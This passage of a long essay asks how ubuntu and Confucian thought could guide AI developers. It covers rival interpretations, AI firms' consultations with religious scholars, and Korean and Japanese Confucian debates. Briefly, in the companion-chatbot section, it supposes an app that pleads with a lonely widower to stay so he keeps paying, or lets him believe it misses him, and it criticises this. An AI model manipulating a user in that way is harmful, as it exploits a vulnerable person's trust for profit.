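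These answers treat ubuntu as a quality of good people, much as the oldest texts do. Others described it as the fact that people are bound together. Gade's interviewees also included former truth commissioners, politicians and traditional Zulu leaders, many of them used to explaining the word in public, so they were not a cross-section of speakers. Even people who know the word disagree about who counts as a person, which changes what the proverb means. Some South Africans of African descent include every human being, while others include only black people, only those whom a community has formally made persons, or only those who behave well.

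Politicians have also used ubuntu. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the Inkatha Freedom Party, translated it as "humanism". Thabo Mbeki, worried about a "moral vacuum" in South Africa, endorsed Shutte's project on ubuntu and appointed two members of its study group. Robert Mugabe, whom Tutu had once praised for showing ubuntu, invoked it in June 2009 while proclaiming three days of peace in Zimbabwe, a year after a violent election campaign.

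### Ramose's language and Metz's principle

In *African Philosophy through Ubuntu* (1999), the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose divides the word *ubuntu* into *ubu-*, being in general, which is always unfolding, and *-ntu*, the point at which being takes a particular form. In his view, neither part makes sense alone, so being human is something a person has to keep doing. Gade quotes his phrase "the fundamental instability of being". Ramose prefers "humanness" to "humanism" because an "-ism" suggests a finished doctrine. On his interpretation, people affirm their own humanity by recognising the humanity of others and forming humane relations with them. He includes the dead and the unborn in the community.

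Ramose's reading of Ubuntu has political consequences. He cites a Sotho legal maxim that a debt does not rot, and argues that the descendants of conquered peoples still have a claim to their land. Forgiveness without restitution would not satisfy him. His argument from grammar, which finds a theory of being in the prefix *ubu-*, is weaker. The same prefix begins the Zulu words for "beauty" and "face", so a linguist could treat "ubuntu" as an ordinary noun. Ramose would then have to rely more on proverbs and customary law, which do support much of what he says.

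Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, wanted a theory that could compete with utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. In *Toward an African Moral Theory (Revised Edition)* (2017), he observes that writers on African ethics had seldom defended a single basic principle to account for all right action. His own principle, first published in 2007, is that "an action is right insofar as it respects harmonious relationships". In such relationships, people identify with each other, meaning they think of themselves as "we" and pursue common aims, and they show solidarity, meaning they help each other for the other's sake. Colleagues who cooperate only for their wages identify with each other but don't show solidarity, while an anonymous donor shows solidarity without identifying with the recipient.

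The verb "respects" matters because a principle of respect rules out convicting an innocent man to calm a riot, which would treat him as a means to other people's harmony. Another of Metz's formulas, quoted by the philosopher Anthony Oyowe, might allow the conviction, since it makes an action right if it "produces harmony and reduces discord". By 2022 Metz had tied the principle to individuals, whom others must respect for their capacity to take part in such relationships. In an earlier article on human rights, Metz also grounds human dignity in this capacity and describes rights violations as severe degradations of it. He offers this as an answer to critics who find ubuntu vague, hostile to individual freedom or fit only for villages. Oyowe replies that the theory veers towards the liberalism it was supposed to be an alternative to.

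### Whether Ubuntu has had its day

In "The end of ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that South Africans should abandon ubuntu both as a way of life and as an ethical theory. They pointed out that new black elites elsewhere in Africa had promoted an African way of being after independence, and that these projects had failed publicly. They also argued that ubuntu suits small communities with a shared way of life and depends on conditions that modern South Africa lacks, and that politicians who invoke it narrow the debate about how to live.

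Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, replied that both scholarly study of ubuntu and its use in politics were only now properly getting started. If leaders misuse an idea, that is a reason to criticise them, and a principle about identity and solidarity can apply to a city or a company as well as to a village. Matolino was not persuaded and answered in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015). In *What Ubuntu Cannot Do for South Africa and Zimbabwe* (2023), he still noted that academic interest in ubuntu had arrived in both countries together with political freedom.

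Metz has the stronger argument about ethics, since a failed policy does not refute a moral principle. Matolino and Kwindingwi are more convincing against the claim that ubuntu is how South Africans actually live. Langa wrote in 1995 of a call for a "return" to ubuntu, which implies that many people thought they had lost it. A developer who wants to reflect African users' values therefore needs evidence about those users, which Metz's principle does not provide.

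### A theory for foreigners?

Some critics accept that ubuntu matters but object to what philosophers have made of it. Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, calls Metz's account brilliant but uses it as an example of a culturally imperialistic way of doing African philosophy. Ramose's reply to Metz was titled "But Hans Kelsen was not born in Africa", referring to the Austrian jurist who traced each legal system to one basic norm. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, agrees that ubuntu is an important value but doubts that one value can explain all right and wrong, and asks in what sense the theory is African. Gade counted 23 articles in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* that used the word, only four of them by Africans.

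The most specific objection is to Metz's method. In *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, Futter applied it to *sophrosyne*, the ancient Greek ideal of self-control and good sense, and concluded that it distorts virtues. The method cannot show whether ubuntu is one virtue among several, the most basic one or virtue as a whole. Gade's early texts support Futter, since they describe ubuntu as a quality of character and never as a rule for judging actions.

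Metz can answer that he never claimed to report what most Africans think. As Oyowe explains, Metz was looking for a justified principle faithful to values found in sub-Saharan Africa, and he hopes that philosophers elsewhere will adopt it. Theory-building also serves more than outsiders' needs. *Ubuntu, umuntu and ubuntu*, a reply to Matolino and Kwindingwi, defends a rival theory in which each person should develop the virtue of ubuntu as the final good. *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society* calls ubuntu philosophy a "remote etic reconstruction", an observer's model of ideas at work in villages and families, but finds it valuable in modern cities. This is a good defence of Metz as a philosopher, but it does not justify an AI company in labelling his principle "what Ubuntu teaches".

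### Ubuntu in AI ethics

Sabelo Mhlambi brought Ubuntu into AI policy with *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. He claims that AI's developers have relied on a traditional Western view of a person as a rational being. On that view, a machine that reasons well comes close to being a person. In Ubuntu, as he presents it, relations with others make someone a person. He concludes that the harms of automated decisions violate this relational personhood. His relational model of the universe is closer to Ramose's metaphysics than to Metz's principle.

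Mhlambi's argument needs a way to separate good relations from bad ones. Suppose a lender's system turns a woman down because her neighbours have defaulted. The system already treats her as connected to other people. Metz's principle better explains why this is wrong, because the lender shows no solidarity with her. Mhlambi could answer that the system uses her relationships while giving the people in them no chance to speak for her.

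More recent work applies the idea to data. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that the usual model treats privacy as an individual's control over data and consent as a single transaction. But when a man pastes his family's group chat into a chatbot, his consent does not cover his sister's messages. The post attributes this criticism to relational frameworks in general, with Ubuntu as one example, so it does not depend on any particular interpreter of Ubuntu.

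Other writers use a general version of Ubuntu that resembles Gade's second group of definitions. *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* describes a philosophy of community, interconnectedness and mutual care, from which it derives inclusivity and empathy. Accountability Lab Zimbabwe's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ubuntu* (2025) starts from "I am because you are", which is close to a formula that the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti published in 1969 about African thought in general. Its panel discussed knowledge as a commons, an ideal that is hard to reconcile with data sovereignty. AI companies have begun to hear such ideas in person. Wakanyi Hoffman, who writes about Ubuntu, took part in Anthropic's consultations.

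### A chatbot as a companion

The choice of interpreter affects what a developer should build. For example, a widower in Durban might talk every night to a companion app that remembers his day and uses the word "we". Metz's principle and Ramose's book both have implications for such an app, although neither was written with one in mind.

On Metz's principle, the app can imitate identity by saying "we", but it cannot show solidarity unless it can care about the man for his own sake. If it has no capacity for such a relationship, he owes it nothing and does not wrong it by deleting it. The company does have duties to him, and it fails in them if it makes the app plead with him to stay so that he keeps paying, or lets him believe that the app misses him. The app should encourage him to ring his sister, because his capacity for friendship is what deserves respect. If he were bedridden and had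 nobody to call, Metz's principle could allow an honest companion. The formula about producing harmony might even excuse some deception if it made him kinder to his neighbours.

On Ramose's interpretation, the man becomes more fully human through relations in which each recognises the other's humanity. The app has no humanity to recognise, so talking to it cannot do for him what a neighbour's visit would, however kind its words. Ramose would also ask why the man is alone and who profits from it, and might point to children who left to find work because the family had lost its land. If the app spoke in his late wife's voice, Ramose would have a further objection. He counts the dead as members of the community, so a company that simulated her would be interfering in an existing relationship. Under Metz's principle, which does not depend on a belief in ancestors, the main question would be whether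 the simulation deceived the man or cut him off from the living.

Both interpretations would condemn an app that drew him away from other people. They differ on the bedridden man and on the dead wife. If a developer wrote only "follow Ubuntu" into a constitution, the model's responses in those cases would depend on its training. Mlanjeni's account of the lost stranger suggests a simpler feature that would help the man find someone nearby who could visit.

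## Whether Confucianism is a religion, and who gets invited as a result

Technology companies seeking outside moral advice have mostly asked religious leaders, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called a surprising about-face for Silicon Valley. Whether Confucians should be invited too depends partly on whether Confucianism is a religion. Europeans have argued about that since Catholic missionaries reached China in the sixteenth century.

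### Missionaries, a professor and a series of books

Matteo Ricci, the Italian Jesuit who settled in Beijing in 1601, needed Confucianism not to be a religion. Educated Chinese bowed before tablets bearing their ancestors' names and honoured Confucius in his temples. If this was worship, converts would have to give it up, and few officials could do so and keep their posts. Ricci concluded that the rites were civil, because a man who set out food for his dead father was showing respect and did not expect him to eat it. But Dominican and Franciscan friars, who worked more among villagers, met people who asked their ancestors for help.

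In this Rites Controversy, Rome's early rulings depended on who had described the ceremonies. It forbade them in 1645 based on a Dominican's account and allowed them in 1656 based on a Jesuit's. The Kangxi emperor endorsed the Jesuit view in 1700, but Pope Clement XI banned the rites in 1704 and again in 1715, and Rome did not allow them again until 1939. The ban led to deaths, including that of Yun Ji-chung, a Korean Catholic whom the Korean state executed in 1791 after he obeyed the ban and burned his family's ancestral tablets.

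Both sides of the Chinese Rites controversy may have described what they saw accurately, because the same ceremony could be civil for a magistrate and religious for a commoner. Xunzi had written some nineteen centuries earlier that gentlemen regard sacrifice as part of the human way, while common people think they are serving spirits.

James Legge, the missionary who translated the classics, reached the opposite conclusion from Ricci's. He believed that Shangdi, the "Lord on High" of the oldest Chinese books, was the God of the Bible, and that Confucius had handed down an ancient monotheism. He argued this in a paper for an 1877 missionary conference in Shanghai, but the organisers left the paper out of the proceedings. By then Legge was professor of Chinese at Oxford. His powerful ally there was Friedrich Max Müller, a German-born scholar who was building a comparative "science of religion".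 Müller counted eight great religions with sacred books, including Confucianism and Daoism, and published Legge's translations in his fifty-volume *Sacred Books of the East*.

The sociologist Anna Sun argues in *Confucianism as a World Religion* (2013) that this alliance did much to put Confucianism among the "world religions". On her account, Müller wanted material for his new discipline, Legge wanted support against hostile missionaries, and later textbooks and university courses adopted their list, but no discovery about China settled the matter. At the World's Parliament of Religions in Chicago in 1893, the Chinese diplomat Peng Guangyu spoke about Confucianism but argued that it was not a religion in the Western sense. Sun's history is a good reason not to trust the label merely because it is familiar, but it doesn't prove the label wrong, since people can reach a correct classification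 for poor reasons.

### A state church and a Marxist's accusation

Kang Youwei, a Chinese reformer, thought that churches helped to make Western nations strong. In 1898 he urged the emperor to make Confucianism the state religion, with churches across the country and weekly readings from the classics, but a palace coup ended the emperor's reforms that September. One of Kang's disciples, Chen Huanzhang, founded a Confucian association in 1912 and petitioned the new republic's parliament to make Confucianism the state religion. Parliament debated the proposal more than once but never adopted a state religion. Another disciple, Liang Qichao, had already turned against the idea. He argued in 1902 that religions demand belief and restrict thought, whereas Confucius taught people to think, so a Confucian church would diminish Confucius.

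Ren Jiyu, the Marxist who directed the Institute of World Religions in Beijing, declared in 1978 that Confucianism was a religion, which he thought had held China back. He argued that Zhu Xi and other Song dynasty thinkers had created a church in all but name. They told people to suppress their desires for the sake of heavenly principle and treated the classics as scripture, and families worshipped heaven, earth, ruler, parents and teacher. Most senior scholars rejected his thesis, but his student Li Shen defended it in a long history of the "Confucian religion" and set off another quarrel around 2000. By then some Confucians, including Jiang Qing, were happy to call their tradition a religion.

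### The arguments

The *Analects* gives some support to each side. Confucius speaks of Heaven as a power with its own purposes. In 7.23, when an enemy threatens him, he says that Heaven gave him his virtue, so the man can do nothing to him. In 3.13 he warns that someone who offends Heaven has nowhere left to pray. The later tradition had sacrifices, temples and a canon. Those who consider Confucianism a religion add that a definition requiring a creator god would also exclude most forms of Buddhism.

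Opponents of calling Confucianism a religion cite Analects 11.12, where a disciple asks how to serve the spirits and Confucius replies that he should first learn to serve people. In 6.22 Confucius advises respecting the spirits while keeping them at a distance. Outside a few modern movements, Confucians have no clergy, initiation or membership, and a Confucian official could also be a practising Buddhist. The philosopher Mou Zongsan took a middle view, calling Confucianism a moral religion that connects people with Heaven through their own moral effort and needs no church.

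Few of these facts are disputed. The disagreement is mostly over how to define religion, and quoting more of the *Analects* could not settle it. Governments have still had to choose a definition because they register marriages and license places of worship.

### Recognition in China and Indonesia

Mainland China recognises five religions: Buddhism, Daoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. A Confucian group therefore cannot register as a religious organisation, and officials mostly treat Confucius temples as cultural sites. In *Christians and Confucians*, the AsiaNews editor Gianni Criveller notes that the authorities have relentlessly promoted Confucianism as the core of Chinese national thought. This arrangement suits the Party, which can use Confucius in schools and diplomacy without having to deal with a Confucian clergy.

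Indonesia has changed its position twice on whether Confucianism is a religion. A presidential decree of 1965 named it among the country's six religions. Under President Suharto, whose government distrusted Chinese culture, the cabinet decided in 1979 that it was not a religion. In the mid-1990s the registry office in Surabaya refused to record the marriage of Budi Wijaya and Lany Guito because they had married in a Confucian ceremony. They sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court sided with them. President Abdurrahman Wahid lifted the restrictions on Chinese customs the same year, and the government restored full recognition in 2006. Indonesian Confucians can now marry by their own rites, have their faith on their identity cards and study it at school.

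Indonesian Confucians have a national council, MATAKIN, that deals with the government on their behalf. It teaches a form of Confucianism that fits Indonesian law, whose founding principles include belief in one God. In this form, Tian (Heaven) is God, Confucius is his prophet and the Four Books, the core texts that Zhu Xi selected, are holy scripture. Congregations hold services with sermons and hymns. Some Confucians in China might find much of this strange. MATAKIN has a clearer mandate than almost any other Confucian body, but that mandate comes only from believers whose religion took its present form partly to satisfy the Indonesian state.

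### Counting Confucians

According to EWTN News' *Vatican to hold first-ever conference of Christians and Confucians*, the World Religion Database put the number of Confucianists at about 8.75 million in 2025. South Korea had 5,616,520 of them, nearly two-thirds, followed by China with 1,737,191 and Myanmar with 813,322. The South Korean figure is about 74 times the number in the country's 2015 census, which asked people to name their religion. Only about 76,000 chose Confucianism, down from more than 480,000 in 1985.

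Much of the gap comes from what the counters were looking for:

| Source for South Korea | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census, 2015 | People who named Confucianism as their religion | About 76,000 |
| World Religion Database, in EWTN News | Estimated adherents, 2025 | 5,616,520 |
| Government report on religious bodies, 2008 | Followers that Confucian organisations claimed | About 10 million |
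| Survey of 400 adults by Yun Yi-heum, 1980s | People with basic Confucian convictions and practices | About 90 per cent |

Hardly anyone in Yun's survey called themselves Confucian, although most of the Christians in it met his test. Polling firms also find few people who call themselves Confucian. When Gallup Korea asked about religion in 2021, 60 per cent said they had none, and nearly all the rest were Protestant, Buddhist or Catholic. A Korean who bows to her grandparents' photograph at the harvest festival may tick "Catholic" or "no religion" on a form without feeling any contradiction, because she sees the bow as something families do.

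The World Religion Database draws on censuses, surveys, scholars' estimates and figures from religious bodies. Its Korean total presumably includes many people who keep Confucian rites or belong to local Confucian associations but would not call themselves Confucianists. Its method seems to differ by country. It lists five times as many Confucianists in Myanmar as in Japan, which is hard to explain unless the Myanmar count includes families of Chinese descent. The five countries with the most Confucianists account for all but about 160,000 of the world total, so Vietnam, Taiwan and Indonesia together can have no more than that. This is plausible for Indonesia, whose 2010 census found about 117,000. For Vietnam, where scholars sat Confucian examinations until 1919, the figure is a poor guide to how far Confucian ideas affect family life.

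These numbers would matter if a company used them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, as The Korea Times reported. If the weights came from the World Religion Database, which is easy to look up, Confucianism would get about a thousandth of the total. Counting everyone who thinks that children owe their parents care in old age, and who learned it in a Confucian setting, would give it a weight at least a hundred times larger, but that count is harder to find. Neither number measures what those people think.

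### Two guest lists

The organisers of the Faith–AI Covenant published many of the names from its first meeting, held in New York on 30 April 2026. The press release from the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities (2026) lists religious bodies including the New York Board of Rabbis, the Archdiocese of Newark, the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and the Baha'i International Community. Two of the listed bodies were Buddhist (Won Buddhism of Manhattan and the Buddhism and AI Initiative), and none was Confucian or Daoist. The release also mentions "other invited participants", so a Confucian may have attended without being listed.

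The dispute over religion cannot fully explain the omission, because almost everyone now accepts that Daoism is a religion, or at least includes one. The number of followers cannot fully explain it either. Won Buddhism, founded in Korea in 1916, had about 84,000 followers in the 2015 Korean census, roughly as many as Confucianism, but it has a temple in Manhattan with clergy whom an organiser can telephone. The Alliance planned further meetings in Beijing and Singapore, where a lack of local Confucians could hardly explain their absence. In Beijing, an organiser who began with China's five official religions would reach the Daoist association but not the Confucians.

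Anthropic's meetings have been longer and more private. The fullest account is a New York Times report by Elizabeth Dias of 29 September 2026, which The Salt Lake Tribune and The Indian Express republished as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*. Christopher Olah, one of the company's founders, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025, and Anthropic has since brought in dozens of scholars from around the world. Dias reports that the company wanted to learn how to apply centuries of moral thought to its models and to raise the possibility that the models might be conscious. At a dinner in San Francisco in April 2026, Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, concluded that his hosts were relating to Claude "like a conscious being".

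Some guests came through personal networks. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Greg Cootsona, who runs the organisation AI and Faith, received an email, while Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University heard through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Both took part in the company's first conversations with Christian thinkers, about 15 of whom met its staff in late March. A meeting in late April added participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. Dias also mentions Catholics and evangelicals, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco dinner and ‘morality push’*. None of these reports names a Confucian or a Daoist. Recommendations are a sensible way to find thoughtful people quickly, but they favour those whom American ethicists already know, who are unlikely to include the head of an academy in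 Guizhou.

In the conversation about machine minds, Confucians could have offered Navon and Olah alternatives to asking whether Claude is conscious. Chenyang Li holds that a machine can have limited virtue without consciousness, and Pak-Hang Wong holds that personhood is something one achieves.

Anthropic has not published the names of the groups and participants it consulted or how it chose them, and it has said little about what changed as a result, apart from the reminder tool. Many guests signed non-disclosure agreements. Dias reports that these barred them from revealing the company's unpublished research, and that Anthropic wanted key parts of many conversations kept confidential. In a video that Hindustan Times could not authenticate, the Vedanta monk Swami Sarvapriyananda said the company would show him things that he could not talk about.

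A company has good reasons to protect unpublished research, but secrecy makes it harder for anyone to speak for a tradition. A rabbi who cannot tell his community everything he was asked or answered cannot get its agreement or correction. Green thought the company was sincere, but he recalled that those present wondered what to do with what they had learned. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, suggested judging such companies by their actions and the incentives in their business model, whatever they intend. Outsiders could apply her test more easily if Anthropic published a list of guests and a summary of their advice, even if the summary did not attribute remarks to individuals.

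### The Seoul colloquium

In August 2026 the Catholic Church held its first official dialogue with Confucians. The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue's *Christian–Confucian Dialogue for Building an Ideal Society* (2026) lists the organisers as the dicastery (the Vatican's department for relations with other religions), the Korean bishops, the Korean Confucian Academy and the Jesuit-founded Sogang University in Seoul. The dialogue's theme linked the "new heaven and new earth" of the Book of Revelation with *datong*, the Confucian ideal of Great Unity.

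The question of how to classify Confucianism had delayed the meeting. Light of Truth reports that the Vatican already had guidelines for dialogue with Buddhists, Hindus and traditional Asian religions when it started work on guidelines for Confucians. The Vatican has held three colloquia with Daoists and will hold a fourth in Malaysia in 2027. Father Paulin Batairwa Kubuya, the dicastery's undersecretary, told EWTN News in an interview carried by Angelus News that Confucianism is still not technically within the dicastery's jurisdiction. He has described both Christianity and Confucianism as "wisdom traditions", the phrase Anthropic uses for the groups it consults. Using this phrase lets an institution talk to Confucians without first deciding whether Confucianism is a religion.

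The Korean academy's president, Seong-Su Choi, sat on the Confucian side with leaders and scholars from South Korea, China, Indonesia, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. The Japanese delegates stayed home after an earthquake. Today's Catholic's *Kuching to Host Vatican Taoist-Christian Colloquium in 2027 after Landmark Seoul Dialogue* calls Ethan Tan Kok Chiang, from Kuching in Malaysia, a "Taoist-Confucian leader", which would fit many Chinese families in South-East Asia better than either word alone. Simon Poh, the archbishop of Kuching, said the meeting taught him that Confucianism is distinct from Daoism.

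The Korean academy apparently chose the delegates, or at least coordinated them. *Vatikan beginnt interreligiösen Dialog mit Konfuzianern* ("Vatican begins interreligious dialogue with Confucians"), from the Austrian agency Kathpress, reports that the academy organised the Confucian contribution. Kathpress's later report, *Vatikan stärkt christlich-konfuzianischen Dialog* ("Vatican strengthens Christian–Confucian dialogue"), credits a "Confucian Academy of China and Korea", though the Vatican announced no Chinese partner. Nobody has published how the delegates were chosen, so a Confucian in Singapore who objected to the choice would not know whom to contact.

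Criveller, who took part, was struck by how many of the Confucians called their tradition a religion. That may partly reflect who organised the meeting, since an interreligious event attracts people who are comfortable with the word. It was also a reversal for a Jesuit university to host. Ricci had defended Confucian rites by denying that they were religious, but four centuries later the Confucians' willingness to call them religious helped make the conversation possible. The visit ended at a shrine to Korean Catholics killed by the state. Criveller blames the killings on a Confucianism that the authorities had turned into nationalist ideology, but Rome's ban on the rites also played a part, as Yun Ji-chung's death shows.

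In the joint statement's passage on AI, as Angelus News summarises it, the scholars found that Confucian benevolence and Christian love both require that "all technological progress actively [enhances] human dignity and ethical values". Hardly anyone at an AI company would disagree, and the line gives engineers as little practical guidance as the Daoists' declaration in Hangzhou. The argument about democracy was more useful. Some Confucians held that government should be for the people but not necessarily by them, because only the virtuous should hold power. The Catholics answered that everyone has an equal right to take part, and the two sides did not agree. A developer could have learned something from the same disagreement if they had been discussing who should decide how a chatbot behaves.

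### A Western category

Some scholars think the problem starts with sorting traditions into religions. Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, told The Korea Times that people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. She thinks religion has become a way of mapping the world, which would explain why a company that wants a diverse group looks for one guest from each faith. Webb Keane adds that people wrongly suppose religion can be separated from culture and politics. Confucianism is an extreme case, because a meal for the ancestors is both a family gathering and a ritual, and under the empire the law punished those who neglected such duties. The Chinese word for religion, *zongjiao*, got its modern meaning from Japan in the late nineteenth century, after Japanese translators had used an old Buddhist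 term for the Western idea.

Their criticism explains why Confucianism fits the guest lists so badly, but many Confucians have since adopted the category. Budi Wijaya and Lany Guito went to court to have their faith recognised as a religion, and it would be odd for an AI company to tell them that the concept is foreign. Dropping the category would also not tell the company whom to invite. It could start from the question it wants answered. Anthropic, for example, has said it wants to know how good character forms. A woman who has taught the *Analects* to children for twenty years could help with that without first having to decide whether she is religious.

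## Whether Chinese interpreters can answer for Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Singapore

Indonesia's Confucian council answers only to Indonesians, but a company that wanted one Confucian adviser for all of Asia might still choose a scholar from Beijing, because Confucius lived in China and the rest of East Asia studied Chinese commentaries. Whether that scholar could speak for Koreans, Japanese, Vietnamese and Singaporeans depends on whether Confucianism is one tradition with a Chinese centre and regional branches, or several related traditions with no centre.

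### One tradition or several

The best argument for a Chinese centre is that the other countries learned Confucianism from Chinese books and for centuries treated one Chinese reading of them as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Korean Confucianism* describes how An Hyang (1243–1306) copied the classics by hand and brought a portrait of Zhu Xi home to Korea. Other Koreans then studied with Zhu Xi's intellectual heirs at a library that a Korean king had founded in the Mongol capital, now Beijing. Later Korean Confucians wrote in classical Chinese and quoted Zhu Xi against one another, so a scholar who knows his work well knows where most of their arguments began.

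Chen Lai, the historian and ICA vice president, gives a mild version of this view in a chapter of *Confucianisms for a Changing World Cultural Order* (Ames and Hershock, 2018). He argues that Confucianism began in China and came to stress a different virtue in each country it reached:

| Country | Leading virtue | Chen's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China | *ren*, with putting oneself in another's place | An early ideal of protecting the people; a society built on family feeling, in which sons inherited equally |
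| Korea | *yi*, righteousness | Purges of Confucian scholars between 1498 and 1545; invasions by the Japanese and the Manchus |
| Japan | *zhong*, loyalty, with bravery | Samurai who owned no land and depended on their lords |

Chen adds that all three countries taught the full set of virtues, but his scheme still favours China. He says that *ren* tends towards universal values but ties Japan's loyalty to an "exceptionalist" ethics. His account implies that Chinese Confucians can speak for humanity in a way that Japanese Confucians cannot.

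Chen's treatment of Korea also shows the risk of answering for someone else. He quotes Jin Zhonglie (the Chinese form of the name), a scholar at Korea University, who thinks Korean Confucians put filial piety and their own families first and lack public morality. Chen suggests that Jin did not praise his compatriots' patriotism because he was reflecting on his own nation, and Chen keeps righteousness as Korea's leading virtue. Jin may be too hard on Korea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia also says Koreans possibly stressed filial piety more than the Chinese did.

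Huang Chun-chieh, a historian at National Taiwan University, defends the opposite view in the same book. He speaks of "East Asian Confucianisms" in the plural and rejects the distinction between centre and periphery. He argues that what the traditions share exists only in the exchanges between them, so no one can use the Chinese version as a standard for the others. The people who passed on the teaching were mostly scholars and officials in China, a hereditary elite called the *yangban* in Korea, and commoner intellectuals with little political power in Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868). Most Japanese scholars who discussed Zhu Xi's treatise on *ren* criticised it, because they disliked its metaphysics.

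Huang mentions that the Japanese Confucian Yamazaki Ansai (1618–1682) asked his students what they should do if Confucius and Mencius led an army against Japan. In the usual version of the story, none of them could answer, and Yamazaki told them to put on armour and capture both sages, because that was what Confucius and Mencius taught. He revered the Chinese teachers but did not think this gave China any authority over him. Many Korean Confucians reached a similar position for a different reason. After the Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century, they concluded that only Korea still kept the true teaching, so they still believed in a centre but no longer placed it in China.

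Huang's position is weakest on the common core. He needs one to justify calling all these traditions Confucian, and he names two elements, *ren* and self-cultivation. But Ogyū Sorai, one of the most influential Confucians in Japan, held that the Way consisted of institutions that ancient kings had created to bring peace, and he thought little of attempts to become a sage by working on one's own mind. Choosing the core values therefore already involves interpretation. Still, Huang's view fits the history better, because the later traditions argued with Chinese authorities as well as learning from them.

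### Korea: where moral feelings come from

Korea's most famous philosophical argument, the Four-Seven debate, began with two lists of feelings. *Mencius* calls four feelings the beginnings of virtue: compassion, shame, deference, and the sense of right and wrong. The *Book of Rites* lists seven ordinary feelings: joy, anger, grief, fear, love, hatred and desire. The four are always good, but the seven can be good or bad. For example, it is right to be angry at a man who beats a child, but usually not at a child who spills tea.

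Zhu Xi's philosophy offered two terms for explaining the difference. Principle (*li* in Chinese, *i* in Korean) is the order that makes each thing what it is, and it is wholly good. Material force (*qi*, or *ki*) is the stuff and energy that things consist of, and it moves, changes and can go wrong. The two are distinct but always exist together. The Korean scholar Kwŏn Kŭn (1352–1409) linked the four beginnings to principle and the seven feelings to material force.

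Yi Hwang (1501–1570), also known as T'oegye, developed this idea, and from 1559 he exchanged letters about it with a younger scholar, Ki Tae-sŭng. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. Yi Hwang held that the four beginnings come from principle and the seven feelings from material force, which explains why only the first group is always good.
2. Ki objected that every feeling is an event in the mind, and every event involves both. Principle has no shape and does nothing, so it cannot produce a feeling by itself. He also thought that the seven feelings cover all the feelings there are, so the four must be the good ones among them.
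3. Yi Hwang conceded that both are always present but replied that each kind of feeling has a different origin. With the four, principle issues and material force follows. With the seven, material force issues and principle "rides" it.
4. In 1572, after Yi Hwang's death, Yi I (1536–1584), known as Yulgok, took up Ki's side in letters to his friend Sŏng Hon. He accepted only the second half of Yi Hwang's formula. In every feeling, material force does the moving and principle gives it direction, as a rider directs a horse.

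The disagreement affected how people should live. If Yi Hwang is right, compassion shows a person her original nature, which she should protect through quiet, reverent attention, especially when alone. He feared that anyone who explained human nature through material force would end up mistaking desires for heavenly principle. If Yi I is right, she has no separate source of pure feeling to protect, and must balance all her feelings as they arise. Ki and Yi I seem to have the more logical position, since it is hard to see how principle can "issue" if it does nothing. But Yi Hwang better explains why alarm for a child at the edge of a well feels so unlike hunger.

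The two sides became rival schools that overlapped with political factions, and Koreans kept arguing about the question into the nineteenth century. Both men now appear on South Korean banknotes. Yi Hwang could cite a recorded remark of Zhu Xi's in his favour, but Chinese scholars had never made the question central. A specialist in Zhu Xi could follow the whole debate without knowing that Koreans regarded it as the main issue.

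### Sungkyunkwan and the family law

Korea also has an institution that can speak on ritual. The Chosŏn dynasty founded Sungkyunkwan in Seoul in 1398 as both a national academy and a shrine, with a lecture hall for future officials and another hall where students bowed to the spirit tablets of Confucius and later sages. Modern Sungkyunkwan University, which dates from 1946, stands beside the old buildings, while a separate Confucian organisation conducts the spring and autumn rites. In 1949 a national assembly of Confucians removed most of the Chinese scholars' tablets and moved those of eighteen Koreans, including Yi Hwang and Yi I, into the main hall, without asking anyone in China for permission.

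The organisation has some influence in Korean homes. In September 2022 it published a simplified menu for the autumn harvest rite and told families they need not fry food for it, a job that had mostly fallen to daughters-in-law. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the eldest son normally led ancestral rites and that women prepared for them but could not officiate. The Chosŏn law code required such rites, and people who neglected them risked a beating or prison.

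Confucian groups had less success with modern law. South Korea's civil code of 1958 forbade marriage between people who shared a surname and an ancestral home, which ruled out millions of possible couples among the largest clans. It also placed each family under a legal head, usually a man, whose position passed to his son ahead of his widow. Women's groups campaigned against both rules for decades, while Confucian organisations defended them as the basis of the Korean family. The Constitutional Court ruled against the marriage ban in 1997 and against the family-head system in February 2005. Parliament abolished the family-head system soon afterwards, effective from 2008.

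Opponents of the family-head system argued partly from history, saying that Japanese colonial rulers had imposed its legal form and that Confucians were therefore defending a foreign import. Settling that point takes knowledge of Korean family registers and colonial statutes, which can't be learned from the *Analects*. The Confucian organisations also didn't speak for everyone who kept the rites, since many of the women who wanted the law changed also prepared the food offered to their husbands' ancestors.

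### Japan: the nation, the people and the abacus

Nakajima Takahiro, a Japanese philosopher, describes two modern Confucianisms in his chapter of Ames and Hershock's collection. Both drew on Wang Yangming, the Ming thinker who taught that knowledge and action are one. They grew out of an expansion of Confucian schooling after 1790, when the shogun's government began to recruit officials by examination and ambitious farmers and merchants started to study.

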